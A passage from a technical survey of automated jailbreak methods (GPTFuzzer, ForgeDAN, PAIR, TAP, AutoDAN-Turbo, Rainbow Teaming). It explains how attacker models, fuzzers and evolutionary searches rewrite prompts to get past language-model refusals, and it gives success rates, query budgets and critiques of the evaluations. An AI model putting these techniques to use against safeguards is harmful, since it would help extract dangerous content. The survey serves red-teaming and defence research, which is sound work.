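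With 100 generations and a population of 10, the search sends 10 × 100 × 50 = 50,000 queries to the target. A population of 30 requires 150,000. GCG performs more evaluations for a single suffix, but it can run them on the attacker's own computer. A company would have a good chance of noticing 50,000 harmful requests to its model from one user.

Across 27 combinations of settings on each model, the best suffix reportedly worked on 91 to 98% of new requests for Vicuna-7B and on 96 to almost 100% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Taken at face value, these rates would mean that evolution needs no human seed.

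There are reasons to doubt this. Lapid and colleagues set up the target model to begin its reply with one fixed phrase if it knew the answer and another if it didn't. They counted a success when the reply began with the first phrase and contained none of five refusal phrases. A suffix could therefore succeed just by switching the opening phrase, even if the rest of the reply was harmless. One of their published successes begins agreeably and then describes a treatment for crop pests, which the request didn't ask for. Llama 2 was also easier to attack than Vicuna, the reverse of the GCG and AutoDAN results, and even without a suffix its replies counted as successes on 16.3% of requests.

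A population of 10 did about as well as one of 30, so the task may not have required much searching. The results table compares evolved suffixes with no suffix but not with random suffixes, which would have shown what evolution added. Lapid and colleagues acknowledge that their suffixes are gibberish and that a perplexity filter might catch them. Their experiment shows that a genetic algorithm using only the model's text output can find suffixes that change how a model opens its reply, but it is weak evidence that the method extracts harmful answers.

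### Mutating a pool of templates

*GPTFUZZER*, published in the same month by Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023), combines black-box access with human-written seed prompts. It is named after fuzzing, a software-testing method that dates from 1990. A fuzzer feeds a program many altered inputs and keeps those that cause a crash or other new behaviour.

The team collected handwritten jailbreak templates from the internet, each with a blank for any harmful question. In every round, the fuzzer selects a template, alters it, inserts a question and sends the result to the target. A judge model reads the reply to decide whether the attack succeeded. The fuzzer adds the new template to the pool if it did and discards the template otherwise. Each verdict is a yes or a no, but averaging a template's verdicts over many attempts gives the search a graded score.

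One of the selection rules that they tested balances this average against curiosity about neglected templates:

$$\text{score} = \bar{r} + c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n+1}}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the template's average reward, *N* is the number of rounds so far, *n* is the number of times the fuzzer has picked this template, and *c* weights the second term. Suppose *N* is 100 and *c* is 1. A template with an average reward of 0.5 after 40 picks scores 0.97, while one with an average of 0.3 after 5 picks scores 1.54. The fuzzer tries the second, since five picks give little evidence of its true quality.

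Yu and colleagues found that this rule could still favour one early success and its descendants, which is the convergence problem that genetic algorithms have. They replaced it with a tree search that spreads its choices over more of the pool. They report success rates above 90% on the ChatGPT and Llama 2 models of 2023, even when they started only from human templates that had failed. Like AutoDAN's ablation, this result indicates that a human seed can help a search even if it no longer works as a jailbreak.

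Goel and colleagues, at Amazon, tested GPTFuzzer on 200 HarmBench requests with a limit of 4,000 queries in total. On GPT-4o, a model from 2024, it succeeded on 28% of the requests. They attribute this result more to how GPTFuzzer used its queries than to its evolutionary method. It tried each new template on all 200 requests, so the limit allowed only 20 templates.

Their successor, TurboFuzzLLM, abandons a template once it has failed on 10% of the requests, so a useless template uses 20 queries instead of 200. It also adds five mutation operators and new rules for choosing templates and mutations based on results from earlier rounds. It succeeded on 98% of the requests with the same budget. When Goel and colleagues removed each addition separately, removing early abandonment lowered the success rate most, to 31%, compared with 54% without the new mutations and 76% without the new selection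 rules.

These percentages count a request as broken if any template worked on it, and the average budget was 20 queries per request. On GPT-4o, the best template alone succeeded on 69 of 100 JailbreakBench requests that the search had not used.

GPTFuzzer has not matched its original success rates on newer models. When Xu and colleagues retested it, it succeeded on 92.5% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but on only 9% for o1-mini, a 2024 reasoning model, and 1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. It still succeeded on 64% of requests to Gemini 2.0 Flash and 56% to Qwen3-235B, both also from 2025. The retest did not include AutoDAN, though it did include AutoDAN-Turbo, a different method that builds up a library of strategies.

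### ForgeDAN: a different score for the same kind of prompt

*FORGEDAN* evolves DAN-style text as AutoDAN does, but its fitness score is the similarity in meaning between the target's reply and a harmful reference answer. Lapid and colleagues had also compared embeddings, but their reference text was only an agreeable opening. ForgeDAN's score rewards the content of the reply and doesn't need the target's probabilities, so the attack is black-box.

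Mutation applies one of eleven operators at random, from swapping neighbouring letters to restructuring a sentence. The program rejects any result whose meaning differs too much from the seed's. The algorithm has no crossover. It keeps the two best prompts from a population of ten, mutates the rest and runs for at most five generations. An attack succeeds only if one classifier labels the target's reply as compliant and another labels it as harmful.

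Cheng and colleagues report the following success rates on AdvBench requests. The first three targets date from 2024, and the last is an unreleased specialist model.

| Target | ForgeDAN | AutoDAN | Handwritten DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.7% | 16.5% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.3% | 11.4% | 23.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.5% | 26.5% | 40.6% |
| TranSpec-13B | 55.0% | 44.6% | 41.0% |

On 137 harmful requests from a company's chat logs, ForgeDAN's rates were within about two percentage points of these.

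The figures for AutoDAN look too low. On Gemma and Qwen, it did worse than handwritten DAN prompts, although it is designed to improve such prompts and repeatedly did so in its own paper's tests. On Qwen, prompts that AutoDAN evolved for one request also succeeded on 62.9% of other requests, more than twice their success rate on the requests they were evolved for. The way the team ran or scored AutoDAN probably lowered its results. ForgeDAN's own success rates may be accurate, but the gap between the two methods is unreliable.

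The ablation is more informative, though it shares some of these problems. Limiting mutation to synonym replacement made little difference. Success rates were still between 56% and 98%, and the simpler mutation did slightly better on Qwen. Replacing the fitness score with AutoDAN's probability score reduced success on Gemma from 98.3% to 5.8%. Replacing the two classifiers with a keyword test reduced success on Qwen from 87.5% to 1.9%, presumably because the search stopped at replies that contained no refusal phrase but weren't harmful.

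This differs from AutoDAN's ablation, in which better mutation produced one of the largest gains. The two papers used different targets and different scores, so both results could be right. Crude edits may be enough when the score is informative, but a search with a less informative score may need better candidates from GPT-4. However, the 5.8% on Gemma is well below the 23.7% that handwritten prompts achieved there without any search. A poor fitness score might fail to improve a prompt, but it should not make the search perform so much worse than the prompts it started with. It is therefore hard to attribute the full drop to the loss of the new score.

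## PAIR and TAP: an attacker model that revises its prompt after each refusal

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), in which a second language model reads the target's replies and revises the prompt after a refusal, as a person attacking a chatbot would. In AutoDAN, by contrast, GPT-4 paraphrases jailbreaks without seeing how the target answered them. PAIR needs only the text of the replies, so it works on commercial models that reveal neither weights nor probabilities.

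### How PAIR works

PAIR uses an attacker model, a target and a judge. The attacker model starts with a system prompt that states the harmful goal, describes the task and gives a few examples. Each round has four steps:

1. The attacker model writes a short assessment of what to improve, followed by a new prompt.
2. The target receives the prompt and replies.
3. The judge reads the prompt and the reply and decides whether the attack succeeded.
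4. If it failed, the program adds the prompt, the reply and the verdict to the attacker model's conversation, and the next round begins.

The attacker model sees the whole history, but the target receives each prompt in a new conversation, without the requests it has already refused.

The judge's verdict is only a yes or a no, so the attacker model has to work out from the target's reply how to revise its prompt. A flat refusal, a harmless answer to a related question and a vague but cooperative answer call for different revisions. The written assessment is meant to help the attacker model choose, since language models often do better when they reason in words before they answer.

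One run of this loop is called a stream. PAIR runs 30 streams for each request, and each stream lasts at most three rounds, so PAIR queries the target at most 90 times. The search stops at the first success. The streams use three versions of the attacker model's system prompt, which suggest role-play, logical argument or an appeal to authority.

### Results on models from 2023 and early 2024

The main test used the 100 misuse behaviours in JailbreakBench. The attacker was Mixtral, an open model with little safety training, and the judge was Llama Guard, an open safety classifier chosen because it rarely mistakes a harmless reply for a jailbreak.

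| Target | Requests jailbroken | Average queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 88% | 10.0 |
| Gemini-Pro | 73% | 23.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33.0 |
| GPT-4 (January 2024 version) | 48% | 23.7 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 4% | 56.0 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 13.7 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | – |

In the same test, GCG succeeded on 56% of requests to Vicuna and 2% of those to Llama 2, using its usual 256,000 evaluations per request. An average successful PAIR attack on Vicuna took 34 seconds and cost less than three cents, whereas GCG ran for 1.8 hours on a data-centre graphics card.

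The query counts exclude the requests on which PAIR failed. If each of those used all 90 queries, the 100 requests to GPT-4 took about 5,800 queries, or 121 per jailbreak. The same calculation for Vicuna gives 22 queries per jailbreak, close to the twenty in the paper's title. PAIR still needs far fewer queries than GCG, but the number it needs per jailbreak rises quickly as the target gets harder to attack.

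Chao and colleagues attribute PAIR's failures on Llama 2 and Claude to extensive safety training. They suggest that attacking these models might require changing the attacker model's instructions, which would bring back some of the manual work that PAIR was designed to remove.

### Refinement or repeated sampling?

The PAIR team's test of stream length casts doubt on the idea that the method succeeds by refining prompts. When streams ran for up to 12 rounds, jailbreaks were most likely in the first or second round, and later rounds added less and less. Results got worse in streams of more than 50 rounds because the attacker model became stuck repeating itself. The team therefore recommends many short streams over a few long ones.

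First-round prompts can't benefit from feedback, because the target hasn't replied yet, but drawing many different ones can still produce a high success rate. If 30 independent first prompts each had a 5% chance of working, at least one would work 79% of the time. Real streams gain less, because their prompts resemble one another. When Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues ran PAIR for *Tree of Attacks* (2023), many of the first-round prompts followed nearly identical strategies. They suspect this happens because the attacker model starts every stream with the same conversation history. Xu and colleagues give PAIR their highest rating for diversity, but that rating reflects more than 100 variants of a prompt for a single goal, and rewording one idea many times helps a search less than trying a smaller number of separate ideas.

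Two other tests show that PAIR, like AutoDAN, gets much of its basic idea from people. With Vicuna as the target, removing the examples from the attacker model's instructions lowered success from 93% to 76%, while removing the written assessment lowered it only to 87%. (The full method scored 88% in the main test, and the paper doesn't explain why this differs from 93%.) The role-play instructions alone accounted for 82 of the 88 successes on Vicuna.

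Neither test removes the target's replies from the attacker model's history. A run with 90 first-round prompts and no feedback would separate the effect of refinement from that of repeated attempts, but this comparison is missing.

Later work offers partial substitutes. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, sent the plain harmful request repeatedly and counted a success if any reply was harmful. On Vicuna, this succeeded for 58% of requests with 5 tries, 83% with 15 and 98% with 80. On GPT-4o, from 2024, the rates were 7%, 7% and 11%. Repetition defeats a weakly trained model but does little against a stronger one. Repetition would have gained almost nothing in PAIR's own tests, because the target's settings made it give nearly the same reply to the same prompt every time.

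Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, compared PAIR with Best-of-N, which makes random surface edits to a request and tries many versions without learning from the replies. They ran PAIR both with its usual small budget and with the budget Best-of-N received, 512 replies from the target per request. The success rates are for the larger of their two sets, which has 60 requests. All the targets are based on models from 2024.

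| Target | PAIR, usual budget | PAIR, 512 replies | Best-of-N, 512 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 83% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 40% | 68% | 45% |
| Llama-3-8B | 19% | 33% | 73% |
| Llama-3-8B with an added defence (Circuit Breakers) | 0% | 5% | 5% |

A larger budget helped PAIR on all four models, so results at its default of 90 queries or fewer understate what it can do. With equal budgets, PAIR did much better than random edits on the Qwen models and much worse on Llama 3. The better results on Qwen don't show that refinement was the cause, because PAIR's prompts differ from randomly edited requests in many other ways, even before the first revision.

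PAIR's success rate also depends on the attacker model. With Vicuna as the target, PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests when Mixtral wrote the prompts, 78% when Vicuna did and 69% when GPT-3.5 did. Chao and colleagues had not expected GPT-3.5 to come last. They suggest that its safety training made it a worse attacker, and that open models are easier to keep to the required output format.

### TAP: branching and pruning

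Mehrotra and colleagues thought that PAIR wasted queries in two ways. Its streams often began with the same idea, and most of the attacker model's prompts had drifted so far off topic that even a full answer wouldn't have met the original request. Their method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), keeps PAIR's loop but arranges the attempts as a tree and removes unpromising ones.

Each round of TAP has four steps:

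1. **Branch.** For every prompt still in the tree, the attacker model writes several revisions.
2. **Prune off-topic prompts.** An evaluator model discards revisions that no longer ask for what the original request asked for. The target never sees these.
3. **Query and score.** The target answers the remaining prompts, and the evaluator scores each reply from 1 to 10. A 10 counts as a jailbreak and ends the search.
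4. **Keep the best.** If there are more prompts than a fixed limit, called the width, the program keeps the highest-scoring ones and deletes the rest.

Each branch has its own conversation history, so the attacker model can try different approaches in two branches without one influencing the other. PAIR is the special case of TAP with one revision per prompt and no pruning.

The table counts the queries to the target for a small example tree, to show how many pruning saves. The attacker model writes two revisions of each prompt, the width is four, and no attempt succeeds in five rounds. The last column assumes that the evaluator discards a quarter of the new prompts, rounded down.

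| Round | No pruning | Keep the best four | Keep the best four and discard off-topic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 6 |
| 5 | 32 | 8 | 6 |
| Total | 62 | 30 | 22 |

Without pruning, the number of queries doubles every round. The width limit caps it at eight per round, and the topic check removes some of those. In general, a round starts from at most *w* prompts (the width) and produces *b* revisions of each (the branching factor). Mehrotra and colleagues therefore give a limit of *bwd* queries for a tree of depth *d*. The experiments used *b* = 4, *w* = 10 and *d* = 10, so a request could take up to 400 queries, although most took far fewer.

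These figures count only queries to the target. In the last column of the small tree, the attacker model wrote 28 prompts, the evaluator checked them for relevance, the target answered 22, and the evaluator scored the replies. That makes 100 language model calls for 22 target queries. Mehrotra and colleagues report a full cost of less than three dollars per request on each of the commercial models they tested.

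Attackers have reason to care most about queries to the target model, because the company that runs it can see them. Limbach and colleagues report that OpenAI suspended their account during preliminary experiments, even though they had a research access grant for red teaming.

### How much better is TAP?

Mehrotra and colleagues compared PAIR and TAP on 50 AdvBench requests. Both methods used Vicuna-13B as the attacker model and GPT-4 as the evaluator and final judge. The average query counts cover all requests, including failures, unlike those in the PAIR paper. The target models date from 2023 and 2024.

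| Target | TAP success | TAP queries | PAIR success | PAIR queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 98% | 11.8 | 94% | 14.7 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 4% | 66.4 | 0% | 60.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76% | 23.1 | 56% | 37.7 |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 28.8 | 60% | 39.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% | 22.5 | 44% | 47.1 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 16.2 | 78% | 40.3 |
| PaLM-2 | 98% | 16.2 | 86% | 27.6 |
| Gemini-Pro | 96% | 12.4 | 81% | 11.3 |
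| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 116.2 | 24% | 55.0 |

The paper's introduction gives PAIR 37.7 queries on GPT-4, but in the results table that is the figure for GPT-3.5.

TAP had a higher success rate than PAIR on every target and usually needed fewer queries. However, TAP could use up to 400 queries, while PAIR appears to have been limited to 60, since it averaged exactly 60 on Llama 2, where every request failed. TAP averaged 116 queries on Claude 3 Opus, so some of its additional successes there may have come from its higher limit. The difference in limits matters less for comparing query counts on GPT-4, because TAP used fewer queries in total.

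The choice of judge also affects the size of TAP's lead over PAIR. TAP uses GPT-4's scores to decide which prompts to keep, and GPT-4 then decides whether the attack succeeded. A search can exploit a judge's mistakes, and a method that selects more heavily on the score has more opportunity to do so. Mehrotra and colleagues found that GPT-4 wrongly accepted 13% of failed attacks. When they labelled the replies by hand, TAP's lead on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 40 percentage points to 18.

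To find out which change was responsible, they removed each one separately, again with GPT-4 Turbo as the target.

| Version | Success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Full TAP | 84% | 22.5 |
| Without the check for off-topic prompts | 72% | 55.4 |
| Without branching | 48% | 33.1 |

Removing the topic check raised the number of queries to about two and a half times the original and lowered the success rate, even though the target received more prompts. According to the paper, off-topic prompts can fill all ten places in the tree and push out the relevant ones. They also tend to persist, because the attacker model was more likely to write an off-topic prompt if the previous prompt in its history was off topic. The drop in success was only six of the 50 requests, so it could be due to chance, but the increase in queries is large enough to be convincing.

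Removing branching causes a much larger drop, of 18 requests. Because a single chain sends few queries, the team ran this version 40 times per request and counted a success if any run worked. Even if the 52% of requests that failed had accounted for every query, each would have used only about 64, or 1.6 per run. The paper allows ten rounds, so most runs must have ended early, presumably because one off-topic prompt left the program with nothing to continue from.

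This version therefore shows that TAP does better than dozens of very short attempts, but it provides little evidence about a long sequence of revisions without branching. Branching may help partly because a search with several prompts can continue after losing one. PAIR, which also makes many short attempts, had a similar success rate on the same target (44%).

### In what sense these loops are evolutionary

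TAP has most of the parts of a genetic algorithm. The prompts in the tree are the population, the evaluator's score is their fitness, the width limit is a simple selection rule, and the attacker model's revisions are mutations. TAP has no crossover, because each new prompt descends from one parent and the attacker model is given only the history of that branch. It therefore can't combine a good setting for a request found in one branch with a good phrasing found in another.

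PAIR is less like evolutionary search than TAP is, because its streams don't compete and the program doesn't discard a revision that works less well than the previous prompt. Each stream continues from its latest attempt without branching, although the attacker model can return to an earlier idea because it still has the full history.

PAIR and TAP differ from AutoDAN mainly in using feedback to guide mutation, since the attacker model reads the reply before it proposes a change. A good attacker model can use the reply to avoid many failed mutations, but a poor one repeats the same mistakes, as in the loops that occur in PAIR's long streams.

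TAP also shares two weaknesses with ordinary genetic search. It doesn't reward variety, so all ten surviving prompts may descend from the same first idea. Like AutoDAN, it has little basis for selection when every prompt fails in the same way, so it breaks ties arbitrarily. This second weakness may partly explain why TAP succeeded on only two of 50 requests to Llama 2, although the paper doesn't test this.

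### AutoDAN-Turbo: keeping what worked

PAIR and TAP carry nothing over from one request to the next, because the attacker model's weights never change and its history is discarded when the search ends. AutoDAN-Turbo (2024) saves what the attacker learns about the target in a library of strategies. Despite its name, it resembles PAIR more than AutoDAN's genetic algorithm.

An attacker model writes prompts, the target replies, and a scoring model rates the replies. When one attempt scores higher than an earlier one, another language model compares the two prompts and describes what changed. The program stores this description as a strategy, together with the reply that preceded the improvement. When the target later gives a similar reply to a different request, the program retrieves the strategies that helped after such replies and passes them to the attacker model.

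As a harmless example, suppose the goal is to get longer answers from a chatbot that replies in single sentences. A question about gardening scores 2, and a request to compare two gardening methods scores 5. The library then stores "ask for a comparison" as a response to short answers. When the next topic is cooking and the chatbot again replies in one sentence, the attacker model receives that suggestion immediately.

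The program still writes new prompts for each request, but it accumulates descriptions of useful changes across requests. The attacker model may receive several of these strategies at once, so it can combine ideas from unrelated searches. This partly substitutes for crossover, which TAP lacks. However, the library is no help when empty, so the program must first attack many requests to fill it.

Surveys classify AutoDAN-Turbo differently. Xu and colleagues group it with PAIR and TAP as an attack driven by language models. Limbach and colleagues place it among methods with fine-tuned attacker models and criticize the effort needed to set it up. Their classification fits less well, because AutoDAN-Turbo learns by adding text to its library and doesn't change the attacker model's weights.

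### Retests on models from 2025 and 2026

Luo and Han ran TAP on the 100 JailbreakBench behaviours, with a limit of 80 queries to the target model per request. They used HarmBench's classifier as the judge and counted a request as jailbroken if any query succeeded. Comparing TAP with repeating the plain request up to 80 times shows how much the rewriting added.

| Target | TAP | Plain request repeated |
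|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 75% | 98% |
| GPT-3.5 | 78% | 67% |
| Llama 2 | 34% | 9% |
| Llama 3 | 33% | 27% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 36% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | 17% | 9% |

On Claude Sonnet 4, the newest model in this test, TAP succeeded on eight more requests than repetition did, but on Vicuna it succeeded on 23 fewer. Rewriting can't help much when the plain request nearly always works after enough repeats, and it may lower the success rate if the new prompts stray from the original goal.

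The 36% on GPT-4o is far below the 94% in TAP's own paper. The smaller budget probably explains little of the drop, because TAP originally needed only 16 queries per request on that model. The requests, the judge and the target's settings also differed, and OpenAI may have changed the model. On Llama 2, TAP's success rose from 4% to 34% in the new results. With changes this large in both directions, the drop on GPT-4o isn't a reliable measure of better safety training.

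TAP also did worse than some simpler attacks. The best set of fixed, hand-designed templates, which don't adapt to the target's replies, succeeded on 98% of requests on GPT-4o with only 36 queries, and on 60% on Claude Sonnet 4. Among the four attacks in the test that used language models to write or rewrite prompts, TAP had the highest success rate on Claude Sonnet 4 but the lowest average across the six targets.

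TAP's advantage over PAIR hasn't held up everywhere either. *LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark based on US criminal law, tested both attacks on Gemma-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, two small open models from 2024. PAIR drew very harmful replies from both models in every category of crime. TAP had a moderate effect on Llama and barely changed most of Gemma's scores. One possible reason is that TAP also uses an evaluator model to decide which prompts to keep, and a poor evaluator could discard prompts that would have worked.

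*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest recent test of PAIR on commercial models, run in late 2025 with the providers' content filters on. A score of 100 means that every response passed.

| Target | Score against PAIR | Average over three jailbreak tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96 | 98.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 75 | 90.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20 | 70.3 |

These are the smaller and cheaper models in their families, so the results may not apply to the flagship versions. The results differed widely between companies. PAIR, a method from 2023, almost always failed on Claude Haiku 4.5 but usually worked on Gemini 3 Flash, which was released later.

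The last column averages PAIR with two tests that use known types of jailbreak, including requests written in code or cipher. To reach 70.3 in that column, Gemini 3 Flash must have averaged about 95 on those two tests. A model can therefore be well protected against known types of jailbreak and still comply when an attacker model rewrites the request. An evaluation that used only the known types would have missed most of this weakness.

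There is much less evidence on larger models. *ADVERSA* (2026) tested a related loop in which the target also remembers the conversation, so the attacker model can build on earlier answers. It ran five conversations with each target and recorded two jailbreaks of Claude Opus 4.6, one of Gemini 3.1 Pro and one of GPT-5.2. With so few conversations, the difference between two successes and one is not meaningful. Only the GPT-5.2 jailbreak followed a revision. The other three came in the first round, before the attacker model had received any feedback, much as in PAIR's original tests.

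The attacker model in *ADVERSA* also refused to write some of the attacks. As a result, the target Gemini 3.1 Pro faced three fewer attack turns, so its measured resistance comes partly from the attacker model's safety training. The same problem may have made GPT-3.5 a weaker attacker model in 2023. If an evaluation doesn't count a safety-trained attacker model's refusals separately, the target will look safer than it is.

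## Rainbow Teaming: an archive of different attacks

PAIR and TAP search for one prompt that jailbreaks one target on one request. Someone has to write each request in advance, and neither method rewards a second success of a different kind, although developers need varied successes to repair a model. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) say in *Rainbow Teaming* that they were the first to treat jailbreaking as a quality-diversity search problem. Most of them worked at Meta, which makes the Llama models.

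### Quality-diversity search and MAP-Elites

Let *f*(*x*) be the fitness of a candidate *x*. Quality-diversity search adds a function *d* that describes the candidate by features the user has chosen. The result, *z* = *d*(*x*), is the candidate's descriptor. For every possible descriptor, the search looks for the best candidate that fits it:

$$x^{*}_{z} = \underset{x\,:\,d(x)=z}{\arg\max}\; f(x)$$

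The search therefore returns a collection of solutions, one for each descriptor. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) uses robot design as an example. If fitness is speed and the features are height and weight, the search returns the fastest tall, heavy robot, the fastest short, light robot, and so on. A slow robot stays in the collection if no other robot of its height and weight is faster.

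Their algorithm, MAP-Elites, stores the solutions in a grid called the archive. Each feature is one dimension of the grid, and the user divides continuous features such as height into intervals. Each place in the grid is a cell, and the best solution found so far for a cell is its elite. The algorithm starts with some random solutions, then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a filled cell at random and copy its elite.
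2. Alter the copy by mutation, crossover or both.
3. Measure the new solution's fitness and its descriptor, which determines the cell it belongs to.
4. Store it there if the cell is empty or if it is fitter than the current elite. Otherwise discard it.

In the harmless search for a sentence with an animal, a colour, a place and some weather, descendants of the dog sentence could replace all the others. Suppose the archive has two features, the kind of animal (mammal or bird) and the kind of weather (rain or snow), which makes four cells. "The brown dog sang in the harbour rain" scores 4 and occupies the cell for mammals and rain. "A gull flew through snow" scores only 2, but it enters the empty cell for birds and snow, where the dog sentence can't displace it. Adding a colour and a place later gives "A white gull flew through harbour snow", which scores 4. A plain genetic algorithm would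 probably have removed the gull sentence before it could improve.

Searching all the cells together can also work better than searching each one separately, because a good solution for one cell may need only a small change to become a good solution for another. Researchers call such intermediate solutions stepping stones. Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small neural networks that had to recognize patterns on an eight-pixel retina, with wiring cost and modularity as the features. In 20 runs of each method, MAP-Elites filled more cells than an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, random sampling and an older quality-diversity method. It also found better single solutions than the ordinary algorithm, even though that algorithm optimized only for performance. Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of four elites and found that their lineages had passed through many parts of the grid.

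They described these experiments as preliminary and planned to repeat them. They also warned that some cells may stay empty, either because no solution fits the description or because the search fails to find one.

### One iteration of Rainbow Teaming

In Rainbow Teaming, the solutions are prompts and the archive has 100 cells. One feature is the risk category, such as fraud or self-harm, and the other is the attack style, such as role play, slang or misspelling. Each has ten values. A language model writes the starting prompts, so the search needs no existing collection of jailbreaks. One iteration then has six steps:

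1. **Draw a parent.** The program picks a stored prompt at random, with the same chance for each.
2. **Choose a destination.** It picks a different cell for the new prompt, with a preference for cells whose current elite is weak.
3. **Mutate once per feature.** The attacker model rewrites the parent to fit the destination's risk category, then rewrites the result to fit its attack style.
4. **Drop near-copies.** The program discards the candidate if its wording is too close to the parent's.
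5. **Query the target.** The target replies to the candidate.
6. **Compare the replies.** If the destination cell is empty, the candidate takes it. Otherwise a judge compares the new reply with the stored reply to the current elite, and the prompt that drew the more harmful reply takes the cell.

Like PAIR, the search needs only black-box access. The attacker model and the judge were both versions of Llama 2 70B.

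The team also used the method to find trivia questions that a small model gets wrong and a larger one gets right, which gives a harmless example of the mutation step. The features are topic, question word and length. Suppose the parent is "Who painted the Mona Lisa?" and the destination is for long geography questions that begin with "where". Changing the topic might give "Who first climbed Mount Everest?" Changing the question word might then give "Where is Mount Everest?", and lengthening that might give "Where is the highest mountain in the world, measured from sea level?"

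Little of the parent prompt remains in this example. In a search for jailbreaks, the attacker model can keep more of a parent prompt, such as its framing of a request. Samvelyan and colleagues expected that a prompt that works for one kind of harm would often need only small changes to work for another.

To identify weak cells, the program uses Llama Guard, the safety classifier that also served as PAIR's judge. Llama Guard estimates the probability that the elite's reply is unsafe, and this becomes the cell's fitness *F*(*z*). The chance of choosing a cell as the destination is then

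$$P(z) \propto e^{-F(z)/t}$$

where *t*, the temperature, is 0.1. The published pseudocode lacks the minus sign, which would make the program favour the strongest cells, but the text describes the opposite preference.

With the minus sign, this preference is very strong. If 99 cells had a fitness of 0.95 and one had 0.2, the search would choose the weak cell as the destination about 95% of the time. Late in a run, nearly all the effort would go to the few cells that still have low fitness.

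Rainbow Teaming chooses a cell before creating a prompt for it, whereas MAP-Elites creates a solution and then measures which cell it belongs to. The team preferred to choose first because a classifier could assign prompts to the wrong cells, and because an attacker model without instructions might miss whole categories. Choosing first also lets the program focus on weak cells.

The drawback is that a cell's label describes what the attacker model was supposed to write, which may differ from what it wrote. The program assumes that *d*(*x*) = *z* without ever measuring *d*(*x*). One of the final evaluations checks whether the reply violates the assigned risk category, but there is no similar check on the attack style, so a prompt in the slang column might succeed for reasons that have little to do with slang.

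Rainbow Teaming also relies on human ideas, as AutoDAN and PAIR do. Samvelyan and colleagues chose the ten attack styles and wrote examples of each for the attacker model. The search can find new combinations and wordings, but it can't add new styles. The researchers list the fixed categories among the method's limitations.

### Why the judge compares two replies

Rainbow Teaming compares replies directly, though it would be simpler to score each reply and keep the prompt with the higher score. Samvelyan and colleagues chose direct comparison partly because earlier research had found that language models agree with people more often when they compare two answers than when they grade one. Scores also have a maximum, and once a prompt reaches it, a better one can't score higher.

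Rainbow Teaming also tested a version on Llama 2-chat 7B that used Llama Guard's probability as the score instead of the usual comparisons. The resulting archive did better than the usual one when Llama Guard evaluated it, but worse when GPT-4 did. The search had evidently found prompts that raised Llama Guard's score without making the replies more harmful. It also reached the maximum score quickly and then made few changes to the archive, while the version with comparisons kept replacing prompts even after most cells held successful ones.

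Another of the team's experiments shows how much such a score can overstate success. They searched for prompts that made four Llama models give unsafe help with cyberattacks, and used the same two automatic classifiers to guide the search and evaluate the result. The classifiers classified every prompt in every archive as successful, but human experts put the success rate at 92% and 94% for the two smaller models and 80% for the two larger ones.

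When language models compare answers, they tend to favour one because of its position in the list. The program therefore presents each pair in both orders, runs the judge four times and takes the majority verdict.

A comparison can also guide the search in a cell where nothing works yet. If one refusal is flat and another discusses the topic in general terms, the judge can prefer the second. Pairwise judging may therefore help where AutoDAN and TAP stalled, although the team didn't test that. But the winner of a comparison may still be harmless, so the team needed separate classifiers to count the successful attacks among the final prompts.

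### The size of the search

A run lasts 2,000 iterations, an average of 20 for each of the 100 cells. Each iteration processes a batch of prompts, so cells get more than 20 attempts on average. The paper gives the usual batch size as 16 in its discussion of costs and as 32 in its list of settings.

| | Batches of 16 | Batches of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates per run | 32,000 | 64,000 |
| Average per cell | 320 | 640 |
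| Average per cell after dropping near-copies | about 240 | about 490 |

The last row uses the team's estimate that the similarity filter discards 24% of candidates. The figures are averages. Because the search favors weak cells, cells that stay weak receive far more attempts than those that improve easily.

Each candidate requires two calls to the attacker model, one to the target and four to the judge. That comes to 224,000 calls per run with the smaller batches and 448,000 with the larger ones. The true number is slightly lower because discarded candidates never reach the target or the judge. The team had between 128 and 256 data-centre GPUs, and a run typically took about two days.

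Rainbow Teaming is an inefficient way to find a single jailbreak. PAIR sends at most 90 queries to the target for each request, while Rainbow Teaming sends at least 24,000 to fill an archive of 100 prompts. Some of these queries produce successful prompts that are later discarded, because a new prompt replaces the one in its cell whenever it draws a more harmful reply. Samvelyan and colleagues suggest that saving earlier versions of the archive could increase the number of usable prompts about tenfold.

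The number of queries matters less to a developer that runs the target model on its own computers than to an outsider whose queries the provider can see. The team also argues that the method is poorly suited to misuse, because it explores many kinds of harm and is unlikely to produce a prompt for the particular one an attacker has in mind.

### Results on models from 2023 and 2024

After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the prompts in the archive worked against Llama 2-chat 7B (2023) and Llama 3-Instruct 8B (2024). The rate was 98% for Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, two open models with weaker safety training, and 90% or more for the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. These figures are averages over three runs, in which GPT-4 judged whether each reply was unsafe.

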